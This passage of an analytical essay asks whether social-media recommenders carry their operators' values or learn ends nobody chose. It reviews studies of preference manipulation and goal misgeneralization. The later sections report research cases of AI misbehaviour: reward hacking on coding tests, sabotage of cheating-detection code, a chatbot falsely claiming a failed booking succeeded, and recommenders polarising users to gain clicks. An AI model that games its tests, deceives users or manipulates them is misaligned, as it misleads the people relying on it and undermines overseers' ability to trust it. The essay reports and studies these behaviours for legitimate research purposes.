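The retrained model that drew users into arguments fits this description well. The team kept it for the extra visits without knowing that arguments caused them, so starting arguments helps explain why the model is still running, much as belonging does for the totem pole. Heyndels would call starting arguments an unintended function of the model. It is less clear whether the designers built this function in, since they did not shape the model by hand as the pole's designers carved the pole.

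### What a feed is for

If describing an artifact means saying what it is for, then describing a feed as multiplication and sorting is incomplete. Critics of the industry start from how platforms make money, and say that a feed is for selling attention, whatever its operator writes about relevance.

The large feeds are free to use, and advertising pays for most of them. Advertising income is roughly the hours people spend, times the advertisements shown per hour, times the price of each advertisement. Suppose users spend 10 million hours a day on a platform that shows 20 advertisements an hour at half a cent each (invented figures). The platform earns $1 million a day, and a change to the ranking that adds 1 percent to the time people spend is worth another $10,000 a day. On this view, operators deliberately chose engagement as the objective because it is the closest measurable thing to what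 they sell.

Miller's test would reveal a gap in the argument, because engagement has another justification. An operator can collect clicks within seconds at almost no cost, whereas finding out what users regret takes a survey that most of them won't fill in. A charity that ran a feed might start with clicks for the same reason. Subscription services also want their customers to keep coming back, so dropping advertisements wouldn't necessarily change the objective. Still, advertising helps explain why an operator would keep using a convenient measure after learning its faults.

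An operator can choose to optimize for engagement without choosing to promote anger, just as a brewer can want to sell beer without wanting customers to drink heavily. If the brewer learns that heavy drinkers buy most of the beer and designs the next campaign around them, it starts to seem right to say the brewer chose heavy drinking. If the brewer learns this and changes nothing, it is fairer to say the brewer accepted it. The business model can show that an operator had a motive to accept angry posts, but not that the operator knew about them. The motive may also be weaker than it looks, since advertisers don't always like to appear beside a quarrel.

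Pitt could accept nearly all of this, because it describes executives who wanted revenue. It gives less support to the view that harm comes mainly from bad operators, since decent managers with staff to pay also want revenue.

### Why publishers might write what they dislike

Operators don't write most of what appears in a feed, so other people must supply the angry posts. David Morrow's argument helps explain why people who dislike such posts might still supply them. In *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, Morrow (2013) disputes the claim that an invention can do more harm than good only if its users have vicious preferences or don't know what they are doing. This version of neutrality is not about values inside objects. A vicious preference is one that someone deserves condemnation merely for having, such as a wish to see an ethnic group oppressed.

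Morrow's counterargument comes from economics. An invention reduces the money, time or effort that some options require, and people then choose differently even though their tastes are the same. For example, Iris loves musicals but lives three hours from New York, so she goes to the local community theater. When a fast train cuts the trip to one hour, she starts going to Broadway, though her tastes haven't changed.

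When many people use a tool, the result can be bad for all of them even if nobody intends harm. Industrial equipment, for example, makes it cheap to catch too many fish. Every crew would be better off if they all held back, but a crew that holds back alone loses its catch without saving the fish, because the others catch them anyway.

Morrow's argument also applies to publishers, though Morrow doesn't discuss them. For example, two newspapers might share 100,000 visits a day from a feed, split evenly when their headlines are alike. Each editor dislikes angry headlines and would give up 10,000 visits a day to avoid running them. If only one paper runs angry headlines, the feed shifts some of the other's visits to it. The table shows what each outcome is worth to each editor, in thousands of visits a day, after subtracting 10 for running angry headlines.

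| Headlines | Feed shifts 5,000 visits | Feed shifts 20,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Both calm | 50 each | 50 each |
| One angry, one calm | 45 for the angry paper, 45 for the calm one | 60 for the angry paper, 30 for the calm one |
| Both angry | 40 each | 40 each |

Whatever the rival does, an editor does better by staying calm in the first column and by turning angry in the second. In the second column, both papers therefore turn angry and end up with 40 instead of the 50 they could have had. Editors switch when the shift reaches 10,000 visits, the point at which the reward for anger outweighs their distaste for it. Their tastes stay the same throughout. If angry headlines draw replies, an operator could push the shift past that point by raising the reply weight, without speaking to an editor.

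Pitt answers, in a line Miller quotes, "You choose to use this machine to commit that act." Morrow could agree, since the train doesn't force Iris to go to Broadway either. But Pitt and Morrow are defending different claims. Pitt can still hold that artifacts contain no values even if he loses the claim that harm comes from people who mean it or do not care.

It is fair to ask whether the editors are decent. A commentary on Morrow's paper on the website of IEET, a technology ethics institute, argues that a fisherman who knows about overfishing and carries on deserves some of the blame. The editors also know what they are doing, and their readers bear some of the harm. Morrow replies that morality doesn't demand constant sacrifice, least of all when one person's sacrifice would achieve almost nothing. That seems to excuse a sharp headline from an editor with salaries to pay, but hardly a story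 about an invented crime. Morrow also argues that some failings are so common that designers should plan around them. On this view, blaming people for being a little selfish is like blaming them for being vulnerable to a toxic insecticide.

The same argument applies to readers through a different weakness, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. Morrow uses this tendency to explain why television displaced evenings of music practice and community meetings. A user who wants a calmer feed but answers insults at eleven at night has the same problem, and the system logs the reply but not what the user wanted.

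Morrow is reluctant to punish inventors for such effects, partly because inventors can seldom foresee them. Early aviators could hardly have predicted the bombing of Dresden. An operator is better able to foresee effects because it can try a new weight in an A/B test first. It can also use the same power to make good behavior easier, a possibility the IEET commentary raises for technology in general. In the example above, both editors would calm down if the shift were brought back under 10,000 visits.

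### Effects that nobody wanted or profited from

Suppose a recommender system learns that a man lingers over posts about illness and shows him more of them. He becomes anxious, sleeps badly and deletes the app. Nobody at the company wanted this, and the company lost a customer, so the business model doesn't explain why anyone would accept this outcome.

Neglect might build values into a system. Miller discusses an HP camera that followed a white woman's face but not a Black man's, and color film that rendered dark skin badly and whose colors were checked against a photograph of a white woman. HP presumably gained nothing from the fault. Miller thinks such failures can reveal what the makers tacitly assumed about whose needs counted, and Heyndels adds that ignorance can be blameworthy when a product will reach so many people. The camera's makers clearly should have tried it on more faces before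 selling it.

The missing test is harder to name in the case of the man with the illness posts. The staff could have asked users how they felt after a month, and perhaps they should have. But if they did ask, and no survey picked up the combination of one person's history and a model's predictions that caused the harm, it is hard to say whose value the feed embodied. Nobody at the company wanted customers to become anxious and leave. Someone who still says that the designers built the effect in would have to identify the decision that produced it and say what people with better values would have decided.

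## The case that a system can pursue ends nobody chose

A third group of writers think software that learns can come to pursue ends that nobody at the company had in mind, and that social media feeds have already done so. They would therefore stop looking for a decision that explains why the man who saw the illness posts became anxious.

### Russell on predictable users

The best-known version of the argument is in *Human Compatible* (2019) by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. He considers a system built to get as many clicks as possible. It could show people what they already like, but he thinks it gets more clicks by changing "the user's preferences so that they become more predictable".

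Suppose a user with mild political views clicks half of the political posts she sees, whichever side they take. After months of posts that push her toward one side, she clicks 90 percent of the posts from that side and hardly any from the other. The system can now fill her feed with posts from that side, which raises her click rate from 50 to 90 percent (the figures are invented).

Russell thinks it is easier to predict what people with extreme views will click on. In an extract on Philosophies of Life, he finds it hard to imagine which articles die-hard centrists would reliably click on. He concludes that the algorithm, "like any rational entity", learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, to increase its own reward. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, though he grants that some humans also contributed.

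But predictability helps the system only if the user reliably clicks on something. A user who never clicks on politics is perfectly predictable, yet the system gains nothing by showing them politics. A passion for sourdough videos would serve the system as well as a passion for a political party. Russell's argument therefore holds only if extremism is easier to induce than other strong interests, which may be true but doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

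The argument also depends on the system being rewarded in training for clicks that come months later. Carroll and colleagues point out that no recommender can make someone addicted in a single step, so a system has more opportunity to shift people when its training counts rewards over a long period. X's ranking model only predicts reactions to each post, so it isn't rewarded for later clicks. Reinforcement learning fits Russell's description better, and Facebook has at least experimented with using it to decide which notifications to send.

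Freitas-Groff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change preferences in the way Russell describes, but doubts that existing ones do. Changing what people want is hard. Any gain from it would probably be lost in the noise of the data, and would be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already want. Freitas-Groff also distinguishes changing people's tastes from giving them information. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may watch twenty of its videos, which gives a system an incentive to introduce such channels. But she may only have learned that the channel exists, without any change in her tastes.

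By 2020, the evidence was already weaker than the book's tone suggested. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) cites studies in which YouTube's recommendations did not tend to radicalize viewers and may have done the opposite, although the studies did not cover earlier versions of the algorithm, which some people considered much worse. *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) describes the evidence for all three of the popular ideas in its title as mixed. Stray works at the Berkeley research center that Russell founded.

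Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, accept Russell's mechanism, which they say other researchers have reproduced in simulations. They add that people can welcome a change in their tastes. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to like them, and would benefit from a feed that brought about that change. Even a reliable measurement of changed tastes would therefore not establish harm unless someone had also asked the users which tastes they wanted to have.

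### Harari on Myanmar

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that "AI isn't a tool – it's an agent," because it can process information and make decisions by itself, whereas knives and bombs do not decide whom to kill. He applies this to feeds in an interview, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*. He says companies gave their algorithms the task of increasing engagement, and the algorithms discovered that hate, fear and greed hold people's attention, though nobody "instructed the AIs to spread hatred and outrage."

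Harari's example in the book is Facebook in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017, when the army was driving out the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook’s Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar* reprints part of his account. He writes that Facebook's algorithms recommended the hate-filled posts of a man named Wirathu to hundreds of thousands of people. Meanwhile, a Buddhist abbot named Vithuddha had sheltered more than 800 Muslims in his monastery and told a mob that it would have to kill him too. Harari, who compares the algorithms to newspaper editors, says they could have recommended sermons on compassion or cooking classes but chose conspiracy theories. Facebook later admitted that it had not done enough to stop people using the platform to incite violence. Harari objects that this puts most of the blame on users and admits only a failure to moderate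 them.

There is little doubt that Facebook mattered in the Myanmar crisis. The chairman of the UN's fact-finding mission told reporters that social media had played a "determining role", and that in Myanmar social media meant Facebook, according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). But his remark covers everything people did on Facebook, including what they wrote and passed on to friends without help from the ranking. To measure the ranking's effect, we would need to know how far the same posts would have spread in a feed that showed the newest first.

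People also made many of the decisions. Members of the army systematically used Facebook "as a tool" of ethnic cleansing, according to an article republished by TRANSCEND Media Service (2018). GZERO Media's *Digital Incitement* reports that in 2015 the company had only two content monitors who spoke Burmese. The next year, Myanmar's largest telecom company launched a stripped-down Facebook and Free Basics, Facebook's program of free access to a limited set of online services. Kissane writes in *Meta in Myanmar, Part II* that the platform's monthly users there more than doubled from a little over 7 million.

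Amnesty International blames the algorithms, but it holds Meta, Facebook's parent company, responsible for them. Fortune (2022) reported that an Amnesty researcher called Meta "completely unwilling or incapable" of dealing with the root causes. In a reply that Gizmodo printed, Meta spoke of holding the army accountable.

*Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong*, a newsletter from the company Electe, makes the familiar complaint that calling software an agent excuses the people behind it. It argues that outrage is a means to revenue, and that people chose revenue as the end in a meeting. Harari's own account makes this objection hard to dismiss. If the companies told the algorithms to increase engagement, then the algorithms used hatred to pursue an end that somebody chose.

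### Three gaps

In Russell's argument, too, somebody chose clicks as the reward. A system can depart from what people wanted in three distinct ways.

| Gap | What happens | Example in a feed |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy gap | The written objective differs from the intended goal | The operator wants good conversation and trains the feed to increase replies |
| Means gap | The system raises the chosen objective by a route nobody chose | The feed increases replies by showing people insults |
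| Learned-goal gap | The system comes to pursue something other than its written objective | The feed learns to start quarrels, and keeps finding new ways to start them even where quarrels reduce replies |

The operators can fairly say they never chose the objective the system pursues only when there is a learned-goal gap. With a proxy gap, they chose the wrong thing to measure, and with a means gap, they chose the measure and left the method to training. A feed can easily have both a proxy gap and a means gap.

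A proxy gap tends to widen when a system optimizes hard for the measure. This is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people rely on them for control.

Part of the reason is selection. Suppose a post can draw replies because it starts a good conversation or because it is bait, and that these two causes are independent and normally distributed with the same variance. In a random sample of posts, the number of replies is a fair guide to the quality of the conversation. But a feed picks the top few of perhaps 1,700 candidates, and on average bait accounts for half of a top post's lead in replies over an ordinary post. If bait has three times the variance, it accounts for three quarters. Publishers who respond to the ranking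 by writing more bait make the measure even less reliable. Platforms have documented such gaps between a measure and what it is meant to capture.

A more careful objective would help, but Russell doubts that anyone can write a complete one. As Quanta Magazine (2020) summarizes his argument, nobody can include and correctly weight every goal, exception and caveat, or even know what the right ones are. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that platforms mistakenly infer what users want from what they do, even though many users seem to regret the time they spend there. Kleinberg and colleagues think this mistake is more fundamental than any one company's incentives, which suggests that a well-meaning operator could make it too.

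The man with the illness posts is probably an example of a system pursuing an end nobody chose. The company wanted a contented customer but rewarded lingering, which is a poor sign of contentment in someone who is frightened. Rewarding lingering was still a decision, although many sensible people would have made the same one.

Russell's and Harari's claims are mainly about means gaps, since a retrained system would drop insults and fear if something else drew more clicks. Researchers have run experiments to test Russell's supposition that systems also learn to raise engagement by changing their users.

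The main form of the learned-goal gap is goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that only coincided with the reward during training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a video game in which an agent earned its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent got past the obstacles as well as before, but it ran to the right-hand end and often ignored the coin. The reward was correct, but going right had always led to the coin in training, and the agent had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

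Language models can also learn behavior that their training did not reward. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a model they had trained on programming tasks after giving it information about ways to cheat. The model was rewarded for passing tests and learned to pass them by cheating. It then misbehaved in ways that had not been rewarded. In one kind of trial, it tried 12 percent of the time to sabotage code meant to help researchers detect such cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it cheated about as much, but most of the other misbehavior disappeared. The same reward thus produced quite different models, depending on a line of text. It is debatable whether the first model had sabotage as a goal or had just learned to act like a cheat in general.

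Nobody appears to have shown that a deployed recommender learned a goal other than the one it was trained on. Evidence would be hard to get, since operators rarely let outsiders study a live system. According to Carroll and colleagues, even researchers with access to a model's internals have no broadly accepted method for demonstrating manipulation. A ranker like X's, whose network only makes forecasts, is probably also less able to develop such a goal than a feed trained by reinforcement learning. If the forecasts generalize badly, users get the wrong posts, which is an error but hardly a rival goal.

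### A test for agency that does not require a mind

Harari calls AI an agent because it makes decisions, while Andreessen says it has no goals because it isn't alive. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent without relying on life or consciousness, roughly as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently.

In the simplest example in "Discovering Agents", a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The cheese is on the right with 90 percent probability, and the floor is icy, so one time in four the mouse slips the wrong way. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese 70 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will start going left. A rock that happens to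 block a pipe isn't an agent, however well it stops the water, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

The experimenter can also find out what the mouse is after. If getting the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese. An operator could try something similar on the angry feed by hiding the reply button on insulting posts and retraining the model on the new logs. If the insults then sank in the ranking, the feed had been ranking them highly as a means to get replies. If they stayed at the top, something other than replies must be keeping them there.

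A thermostat on its own fails the test, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone had altered the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do that, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. The same reasoning applies to a gun. If bullets cured people, a gun would fire exactly as it does now, and only the gunmaker and the person holding it would behave differently.

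Like a thermostat or a gun, a ranking model that has stopped learning changes only when a person understands that it should. But operators keep retraining their models, and much of that process is automatic. If users lost interest in insults, the next version of the model would show fewer of them, and no engineer would need to know why. Kenton and colleagues argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, and for a ranking model that process is partly software.

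A feed's training determines what it adapts to. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a feed can show a user either a recipe, with a 12 percent chance of a click, or a jab at his football club, with a 10 percent chance. In one case, the jab has no later effect, and in the other, it makes him a little more quarrelsome, which adds 0.05 expected clicks over the following month.

| | Jab has no later effect | Jab makes him more quarrelsome |
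|---|---|---|
| Recipe, clicks now and later | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Jab, clicks now and later | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 |
| Feed ranked by next-click prediction | Shows the recipe | Shows the recipe |
| Feed trained for long-term engagement | Shows the recipe | Shows the jab |

The next-click feed does the same thing in both worlds, so it isn't choosing posts for their later effects on the user. It does adapt to immediate effects, provided the operator retrains it. If the jab's chance of a click rose to 14 percent, the next version would put the jab first. The feed trained for long-term engagement changes its choice because of how the jab changes the user, and Russell's argument requires this behavior.

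In practice the two kinds of feed are harder to separate. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, and other colleagues had earlier proposed that a recommender should maximize clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change them. Kenton and colleagues found that whether this works depends on where the predictions come from. If engineers fit them to past clicks, as is common, the predictions reflect how people react after a post has influenced them, so the system still adapts to that influence. A/B tests that select for return visits can make the system adapt to its influence over longer periods, even if the ranking formula covers only the next click.

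So Harari has a point that feeds differ from knives, as long as the retraining counts as part of the feed. But the test is easy to pass, and passing it shows only that a system adapts toward something. An ordinary feed adapts toward clicks or replies, which the operator picked.

The answer also depends on how much of the situation we describe. Kenton and colleagues note that if a description omits an agent's ultimate goal, whatever leads directly to that goal will look like the goal itself. If we describe only posts and clicks, clicks look like the goal and the feed looks like the agent. If we also include advertising income, and staff who would change the weights if clicks stopped producing it, clicks become a means and the company becomes the agent. Harari gives the narrower description and Electe the wider one, and both can be accurate.

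## Whether systems learn to change their users without being told to

A feed can raise its click rate by finding posts that suit its users or by changing its users to suit the posts. If the operator intended only better matching, the second method is a means gap, and Russell thinks it is the one feeds use. Researchers have built small artificial cases in which they can see exactly when training leads to this behavior.

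### Auto-induced distributional shift

A learning system's inputs follow some distribution, which for a feed is the mix of people who use it and what each tends to click. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in that distribution caused by the system's own outputs. The change can affect who uses the service, as when inflammatory posts drive moderate readers away. It can also affect what the remaining users want. People who have seen a false story once, for example, tend to find it more believable the next time.

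Such a shift can be harmless or even welcome. A good collision alarm reduces collisions, which changes the data it works on. The shift becomes a problem when the designers meant the system to predict users as they are. Krueger and colleagues regard this as a form of cheating, because the system has changed the task instead of solving it.

Between having an incentive and acting on it, they add a middle stage that depends on the training method:

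- An incentive is *present* if the behavior would improve the system's measured performance.
- It is *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behavior more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is *hidden*.
- It is *pursued* if the trained system actually behaves that way.

Suppose an operator judges a feed by how accurately it predicts clicks, and quarrelsome users are the easiest to predict. The feed then has an incentive to drive other users away, regardless of how it is trained. Training that scores each prediction immediately hides this incentive, because users leave later. Training that compares results over several weeks may reveal it, though the feed may still never act on it.

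Hiding the incentive to change users' tastes doesn't prevent a system from changing them, and tastes can still change for other reasons. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping tastes fixed, because people also change their minds after hearing a good argument.

### A prediction problem with a shortcut

The paper's simplest test has no users. At every step, a program guesses two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and is penalized by the squared error of each guess. If both numbers have a variance of 1, guessing c for either one gives an average penalty of 1 + c². The best guess is therefore zero for both, which gives an average total penalty of 2 per step.

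The test also contains a shortcut. Whenever the guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number is exactly zero at the next step instead of random. A guess of 0.51 brings a penalty of 1 + 0.51², or about 1.26, which is 0.26 more than the penalty for a guess of zero. One step later, it removes the entire penalty for the first number.

| Guesses | Cost of first number | Cost of second number | Total |
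|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0, at every step | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 0.51, at the first step | 1 | 1.26 | 2.26 |
| 0 and 0.51, at every later step | 0 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

Over ten steps, honest guessing leads to a total loss of 20, while the shortcut leads to 13.6. In a feed, the slightly wrong guess would correspond to a recommendation slightly worse than the best available, and the lost randomness would correspond to a user who has become predictable.

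Ordinary training misses the shortcut. After each step, it moves each guess in the direction that would have lowered the penalty at that step. The expected penalty for the second guess, 1 + c², has a slope of 2c, so training pushes any positive guess back toward zero. The saving comes one step later and on the other number, and the calculation doesn't connect it to c. When Krueger and colleagues trained programs this way, they almost never used the shortcut, although the incentive to use it was present.

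They then added an outer loop called population-based training. It runs many learners side by side and at regular intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. By chance, some learner's second guess will drift above 0.5. While it stays there, that learner's loss is about 1.26 per step, compared with about 2 for the others, so the loop is likely to rank it among the best and copy it. With large populations, learners often ended up using the shortcut, and more frequent comparisons made this more likely.

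The measure was squared error throughout, and the outer loop evaluated performance only on the last step of each interval. But a learner's performance on that step benefits from what it did on the step before. Krueger and colleagues conclude that a performance measure specifies only the ends, and that the choice of learning algorithm helps to specify the means. An engineer could therefore create a means gap by changing how a system trains, even if its written objective stays the same.

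A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a point on the current move and raises it by a full point on the next. The researchers set the agent to count only its immediate reward, so it should always defect. Agents did so under ordinary training, but often cooperated under population-based training.

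Some agents also cooperated without any outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, produced agents that mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, although it too ignored future rewards. These agents usually repeated their last move, so most of their cooperation followed earlier cooperation and looked more profitable than it was. They cooperated only when given a contrived start, with a false memory of a bad defection, and otherwise always defected. The result is still a warning to engineers who assume that a system set to ignore future rewards will behave as if it had no effect on the future.

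### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten kinds of user and ten kinds of article. They built the simulation so that seeing an article at the top raises a user's interest in its topic, and users who like the top article come back more often. A small neural network learns to predict what the next visitor will click, and the site uses its predictions to choose the top article. The audience therefore drifts in every run, and the researchers tested whether an outer loop that selects for accuracy makes it drift more.

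In Krueger and colleagues' experiment with 20 learners, selecting among them every ten steps made predictions accurate sooner than without selection. The audience also changed faster, and users' interests moved further from where they had started. After a few hundred steps, a single kind of user typically made up the whole audience. Among learners of equal accuracy, selection increased the drift only above about 60 percent accuracy and reduced it below that. Apparently only fairly competent predictors could take advantage of the incentive to change users. The results also held only if the mix of users changed faster than individual users' interests did.

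The proposed remedy, context swapping, keeps several copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step, so that the next learner benefits from any change. Because the outer loop ranks learners against one another, a learner that invests in its environment helps a competing learner. This worked well in the two simple tests, although populations of ten with selection at every step still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

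On the simulated news site, the remedy of context swapping made no significant difference to the drift when the outer loop was running. Without the loop, it mainly made the network learn worse. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the copies of the audience diverge, so good predictions for one are no longer good for the next.

### A/B testing as an outer loop

An A/B test resembles population-based training because both compare versions over some interval and keep the winner. Krueger and colleagues don't discuss A/B tests, so this is only an analogy, but an invented example shows how the same thing could happen in an A/B test.

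Suppose version A gets 10 clicks a day from each user. Version B gets 9.8 on the first day, but it alters its users' tastes so that their daily clicks rise by 0.05 each day. In a three-day test, B averages 9.85 and loses. In a two-week test, it averages 10.125 and wins, and the operator gives it to everyone, perhaps without knowing why it won.

The operator could prevent this by randomly reassigning users to versions every morning. Both versions would then get equally altered users, and as long as altered users click more under either version, B would stay 0.2 behind however long the test ran. This is context swapping applied to people, and it might work better than it did on the simulated news site because all the versions would share one audience.

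The analogy is weakest in the number of versions compared. An A/B test usually compares a handful, whereas the outer loop in the simple tests needed large populations to find the shortcut reliably. Engineers also choose how the versions differ, so a test can only select a version that changes users if someone has happened to build one. The gain must also be large enough to distinguish from noise. But a platform may run tests for years, and retraining can introduce differences that no engineer chose.

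### Safe shifts

The simple tests have a known right answer, but an operator has to infer users' tastes from clicks alone. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), including Russell, proposed a way to estimate, before launching a recommender, how it would change its users.

In their model, one list of numbers describes a user's preferences at a given moment and another describes each item. Combining the two lists, as X's similarity search does, gives the item's value to that user. The user usually picks one of the more valuable items on offer, and the user's preferences then change. A neural network learns from old logs which preferences would explain people's choices and how those preferences changed. It can then simulate how the same users would behave with a recommender they have never used.

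To decide which changes are worrying, Carroll and colleagues define "safe shifts", meaning changes that the designers are willing to trust. They use two. In one, the user keeps the preferences they started with. In the other, preferences develop as they would if the recommender picked items at random, which the paper calls natural preference shifts. The researchers then take the items a user chose under the new recommender and ask what they would have been worth to the same user with safe preferences:

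gap = sum over all steps of (value under the new preferences − value under the safe preferences)

If a feed turned a keen gardener into an angry football fan, it would suit the person's new tastes well and their original tastes badly, so the gap between how well it suited each would be large.

The test used simulated users who all began with similar tastes. Users whose tastes fell in either of two regions of the space of possible tastes chose less randomly, which made them easier to satisfy. The table shows the total value of users' choices, judged by three sets of tastes. A next-step recommender optimizes only for satisfying the user now, while a long-horizon one also optimizes for later engagement. The penalized versions are also rewarded for suiting the safe preferences.

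| Recommender | By the user's current tastes | By the tastes they started with | By the tastes a random feed would have produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Next-step, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got 31 percent more engagement than the next-step one, but its recommendations had no value when judged by users' original tastes. It drove most users' tastes to the same region. The next-step recommender pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

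The next-step recommender had no incentive to change users' tastes, because its training gave it no credit for later engagement. It offered what suited the simulated users at the time, but it could still change their tastes, because these users adapt to what they expect to see. A change in users' tastes is therefore not enough to show that the system had an incentive to cause it. If an operator trains a recommender to ignore later engagement, the recommender loses the incentive to change people but may go on changing them.

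A more recent simulation, by Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, also found changes under ordinary recommenders. They started from the real records of about 1,000 Amazon shoppers and 366 listeners on the music site Last.fm, then let simulated users make choices and periodically retrained a range of standard recommenders on the results. Each user's consumption became less varied over time with every recommender tested. But how often users followed the recommendations mainly affected how varied their consumption was, not how that variety later changed. Some of the decline may therefore come from how the simulation modeled users' own choices, which drew heavily on items they had chosen before.

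The penalty in the table made the long-horizon recommender much better by both sets of safe preferences but cut its engagement by 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but an operator that depends on advertising would probably disagree. The penalty still helped when the researchers trained the recommender on estimated users instead of the true simulated ones. The estimated total score for the unpenalized system was too high, at 7.17 compared with a true score of 3.36, but the estimates ranked the two systems correctly.

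A random feed is also an odd standard for what is natural. It shows people whatever publishers produce, and if publishers have learned from earlier feeds to write angry posts, a random selection will be angry too. The penalty treats a new interest in opera much like a new interest in quarrelling. Carroll and colleagues accept that it will flag some harmless changes, and they don't want a system designed to keep people as they are.

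### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a precise test for whether a recommender is acting on an incentive to influence its users' preferences. They compare it with the same system trained in a world where recommendations have no effect on preferences. If the two would recommend something different in at least one situation, the real system exploits user tampering. They call tampering merely "learnable" when the system could gain by influencing preferences, and they think this is true of practically all the leading designs that use reinforcement learning.

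In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows each user 30 political posts, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for every click. A strongly left-wing user starts out clicking 40 percent of left-wing posts and 10 percent of the others. Drawing on research with real social media users, they assumed that posts from the opposing side make partisans more partisan.

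The recommender learned a three-stage strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which political side the user was on. In the second quarter, it showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts, which they seldom clicked. In the second half, it showed these users left-wing posts, and they were now more left-wing and clicked more of them. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whom it couldn't polarize, mostly got the posts they already liked. The recommender also used this strategy on four kinds of user that were not included in its training.

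This is close to what Russell describes, except that the recommender makes people more extreme by showing them the other side. An auditor looking for one-sided feeds might have found nothing wrong in the first half of the session.

The tampering strategy got surprisingly few extra clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a simple rule that picks sources at random for ten posts and then sticks with whichever has done best. The rule got about as many clicks, perhaps partly because its random phase also polarizes people a little by accident. This fits Freitas-Groff's suspicion that the gains from changing people are small. Training still repeatedly produced the tampering strategy, but the researchers had chosen a simple form of Q-learning that, unlike the neural networks used on large platforms, is certain to find the best strategy eventually.

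An operator could also deliberately train a system to produce the same result. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, designed rewards to encourage simulated recommenders to polarize or depolarize their users. Sparr presents this as a future risk, not as something platforms are known to do. Still, an investigator could not tell from users' polarization alone whether the operator had intended it.

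### Language models trained on users' reactions

Chatbot makers can train on their users' reactions, much as feed operators do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

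Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave bad ratings when told about it, so the model learned to say the booking had gone through. In another, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and it learned to encourage drug use or violence in people who would reward it for doing so. Even when only 2 percent of users gave such rewards, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions. It gave everyone else sound advice, and its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity hardly changed.

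Two obvious remedies helped only partly. Adding ordinary safety data, until it made up as much as three quarters of the training material, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

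The harm emerged in conversations of only one or two turns, and training over as many as ten was too unstable to make it much worse. Training that optimizes only for near-term reward can still teach a system to influence users when the reward follows the influence almost at once, as it does when a feed provokes a user into replying on the spot.

Most of these results, though, concern a model that finds users who will reward bad behavior, rather than one that makes users more willing to reward it. The closest example of a model changing its users came from a setting where simulated users were undecided about, for example, trying a cigarette. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made the users more likely to try it. They then enjoyed it and gave the model's later messages better ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic.

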